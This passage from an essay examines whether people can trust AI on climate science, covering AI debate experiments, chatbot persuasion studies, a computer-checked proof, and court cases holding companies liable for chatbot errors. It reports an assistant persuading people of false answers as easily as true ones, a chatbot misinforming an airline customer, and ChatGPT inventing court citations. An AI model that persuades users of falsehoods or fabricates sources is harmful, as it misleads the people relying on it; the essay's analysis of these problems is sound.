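Rahman's team used climate claims only in an additional experiment, with AI judges instead of human ones. On the COVID-19 claims, AI judges instructed to imitate particular people were more accurate than the human judges, reaching 78.5 percent accuracy after debates. But a layperson who relied on such a judge would have to trust another AI system.

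Elasky and Nakasako got mostly negative results when they let the debaters choose their own answers to programming and reasoning problems. Debate did worse than a single adviser in 11 of 16 conditions, and showing the judge the debaters' answers without their arguments worked at least as well as debate or a single adviser. When both debaters were wrong, judges tended to endorse whichever argument sounded plausible. This couldn't happen in Rahman's experiment because one side was always right, but outside an experiment both sides can be wrong.

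Climinator, an automated fact-checker for climate claims, uses debate differently. It includes an "Advocate" that challenges mainstream findings, for example on sea level rise, so that the other parts of the system have to address contrarian arguments before reaching a verdict. *Building CLIMINATOR to Combat Misinformation in a Changing Climate* reports that the system classifies specialized climate claims more accurately than general-purpose models do. This comparison measures the system's accuracy and doesn't test whether its debates help laypeople to judge.

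### Repeating Anderson's search with a chatbot

A citizen who asks a chatbot about global warming today will probably get the right answer sooner than Anderson did in 2010. On a page from Opper, an AI company, five models assessed research on global warming, and all five concluded that human emissions are the main cause of recent warming. Claude Opus 4.7 called this position "overwhelmingly more supported" and criticized contrarian studies for cherry-picking. The AI tool that reviewed a draft for the Energy Department's contrarian authors in 2025 had made a similar criticism.

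One company's page is only an illustration, and the five models' answers are not independent of one another. Anderson's search also led to evidence about whom to trust, whereas Claude's answer cites the cooling of the upper atmosphere and the chemical signature of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, which is first-order evidence that most users can't assess. They can ask the chatbot how many specialists agree and who disagrees, and then open the sources. If they stop at the first answer, they are trusting the company that trained the system, much as Anderson's citizen trusts Wikipedia's editors, though the editors at least leave a public record of their arguments.

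*Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which talking to ChatGPT reduced both skeptics' specific reservations and their general skepticism about climate change. The paper's own experiment tested 1,201 people who were already concerned about climate change. They began a conversation with a chatbot to learn about climate action, without knowing that a quiz would follow, and afterward had fewer misconceptions and stronger intentions to take effective action.

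The size of such effects may depend on how researchers measure belief. *Just the Facts* (2026) examines a similar method for reducing belief in conspiracy theories, in which people explain a belief, then rate an AI-written summary of it before and after a conversation. Explaining a belief can itself expose gaps in it. Because the summary often includes people's particular reasons, a lower rating may mean only that they have given up one of those reasons.

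Skeptics who volunteer for an experiment may also be more open than those who post online. *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025) describes a bot account that replied to climate change deniers on social media. Of 15 deniers whose posts were neutral or curious, four expressed a more positive attitude afterward. One of them asked for evidence, received a link and then argued that sea level measurements weren't accurate enough to prove anything. The study had no comparison group, so it's unclear whether the bot caused the four changes.

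Even a large effect wouldn't show that skeptics had become better at recognizing expertise. In the experiments by Jones's team, an assistant could talk people into false answers about as easily as true ones. A chatbot that brings skeptics closer to the scientific consensus does so because its developers trained it on good sources and didn't instruct it to argue the other side. A sponsor could instruct it to argue against the consensus, and the conversation might feel just as helpful.

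### Proofs that a computer can check

For some claims, the trustworthiness of the source hardly matters. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI system, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) in the newsletter Understanding AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The communities that develop Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, confirmed the result with his own computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*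 (2026). He also confirmed a later version of only 76,000 lines.

Lean's checker would have rejected a false step however convincing it sounded, so neither Anthropic's obvious interest in the result nor the fact that no human could read 17 million lines with care is a reason for doubt. People still have to trust that the checker works and that the statement it checked is the real Riemann hypothesis, not an easier one that looks similar. But the part of Lean that does the checking is small, and any specialist can examine the statement. Most laypeople will rely on those specialists, who don't have to trust Alpöge or Claude.

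Few policy questions are like this. A computer can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but not whether the premises are true, for example whether a thermometer was in the shade. Parts of climate science come close. Muir Russell's team reproduced the temperature record with its own program, though it still had to accept the station data. To decide whether greenhouse gases endanger public health, a government also has to predict how people will adapt and judge how much risk is acceptable. No proof about those questions can start from premises that everyone accepts.

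### Who answers for the testimony

Epistemic responsibility, in Anderson's sense, requires someone who is accountable to other inquirers. Phil Jones had to explain his emails to a parliamentary committee, and the journals that published Willie Soon could ask him to correct his disclosures. A chatbot can produce an apology, but it has no career or reputation to protect, and its developer may replace it with a new version a few weeks later. Responsibility for what it says therefore has to fall on people and companies.

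Courts have begun to hold people and companies responsible for errors made by the AI systems they use. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounts for bereaved travelers. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline responsible because it had put the chatbot on its website. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The lawyers were responsible because they had vouched for ChatGPT's output without checking it.

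Both cases involved a specific falsehood and an identifiable person who relied on it. A chatbot that slightly overstates scientific uncertainty to millions of voters harms no one in particular, so nobody may be able to sue. Only developers can correct such an error at its source. They can be answerable in something like Anderson's sense if they let outsiders test their systems, publish the unfavorable results, and keep old versions available so that critics can reproduce a faulty answer. An official who bases a decision on a chatbot's advice remains responsible for that decision, as Wright was for choosing the five people who wrote his department's report.
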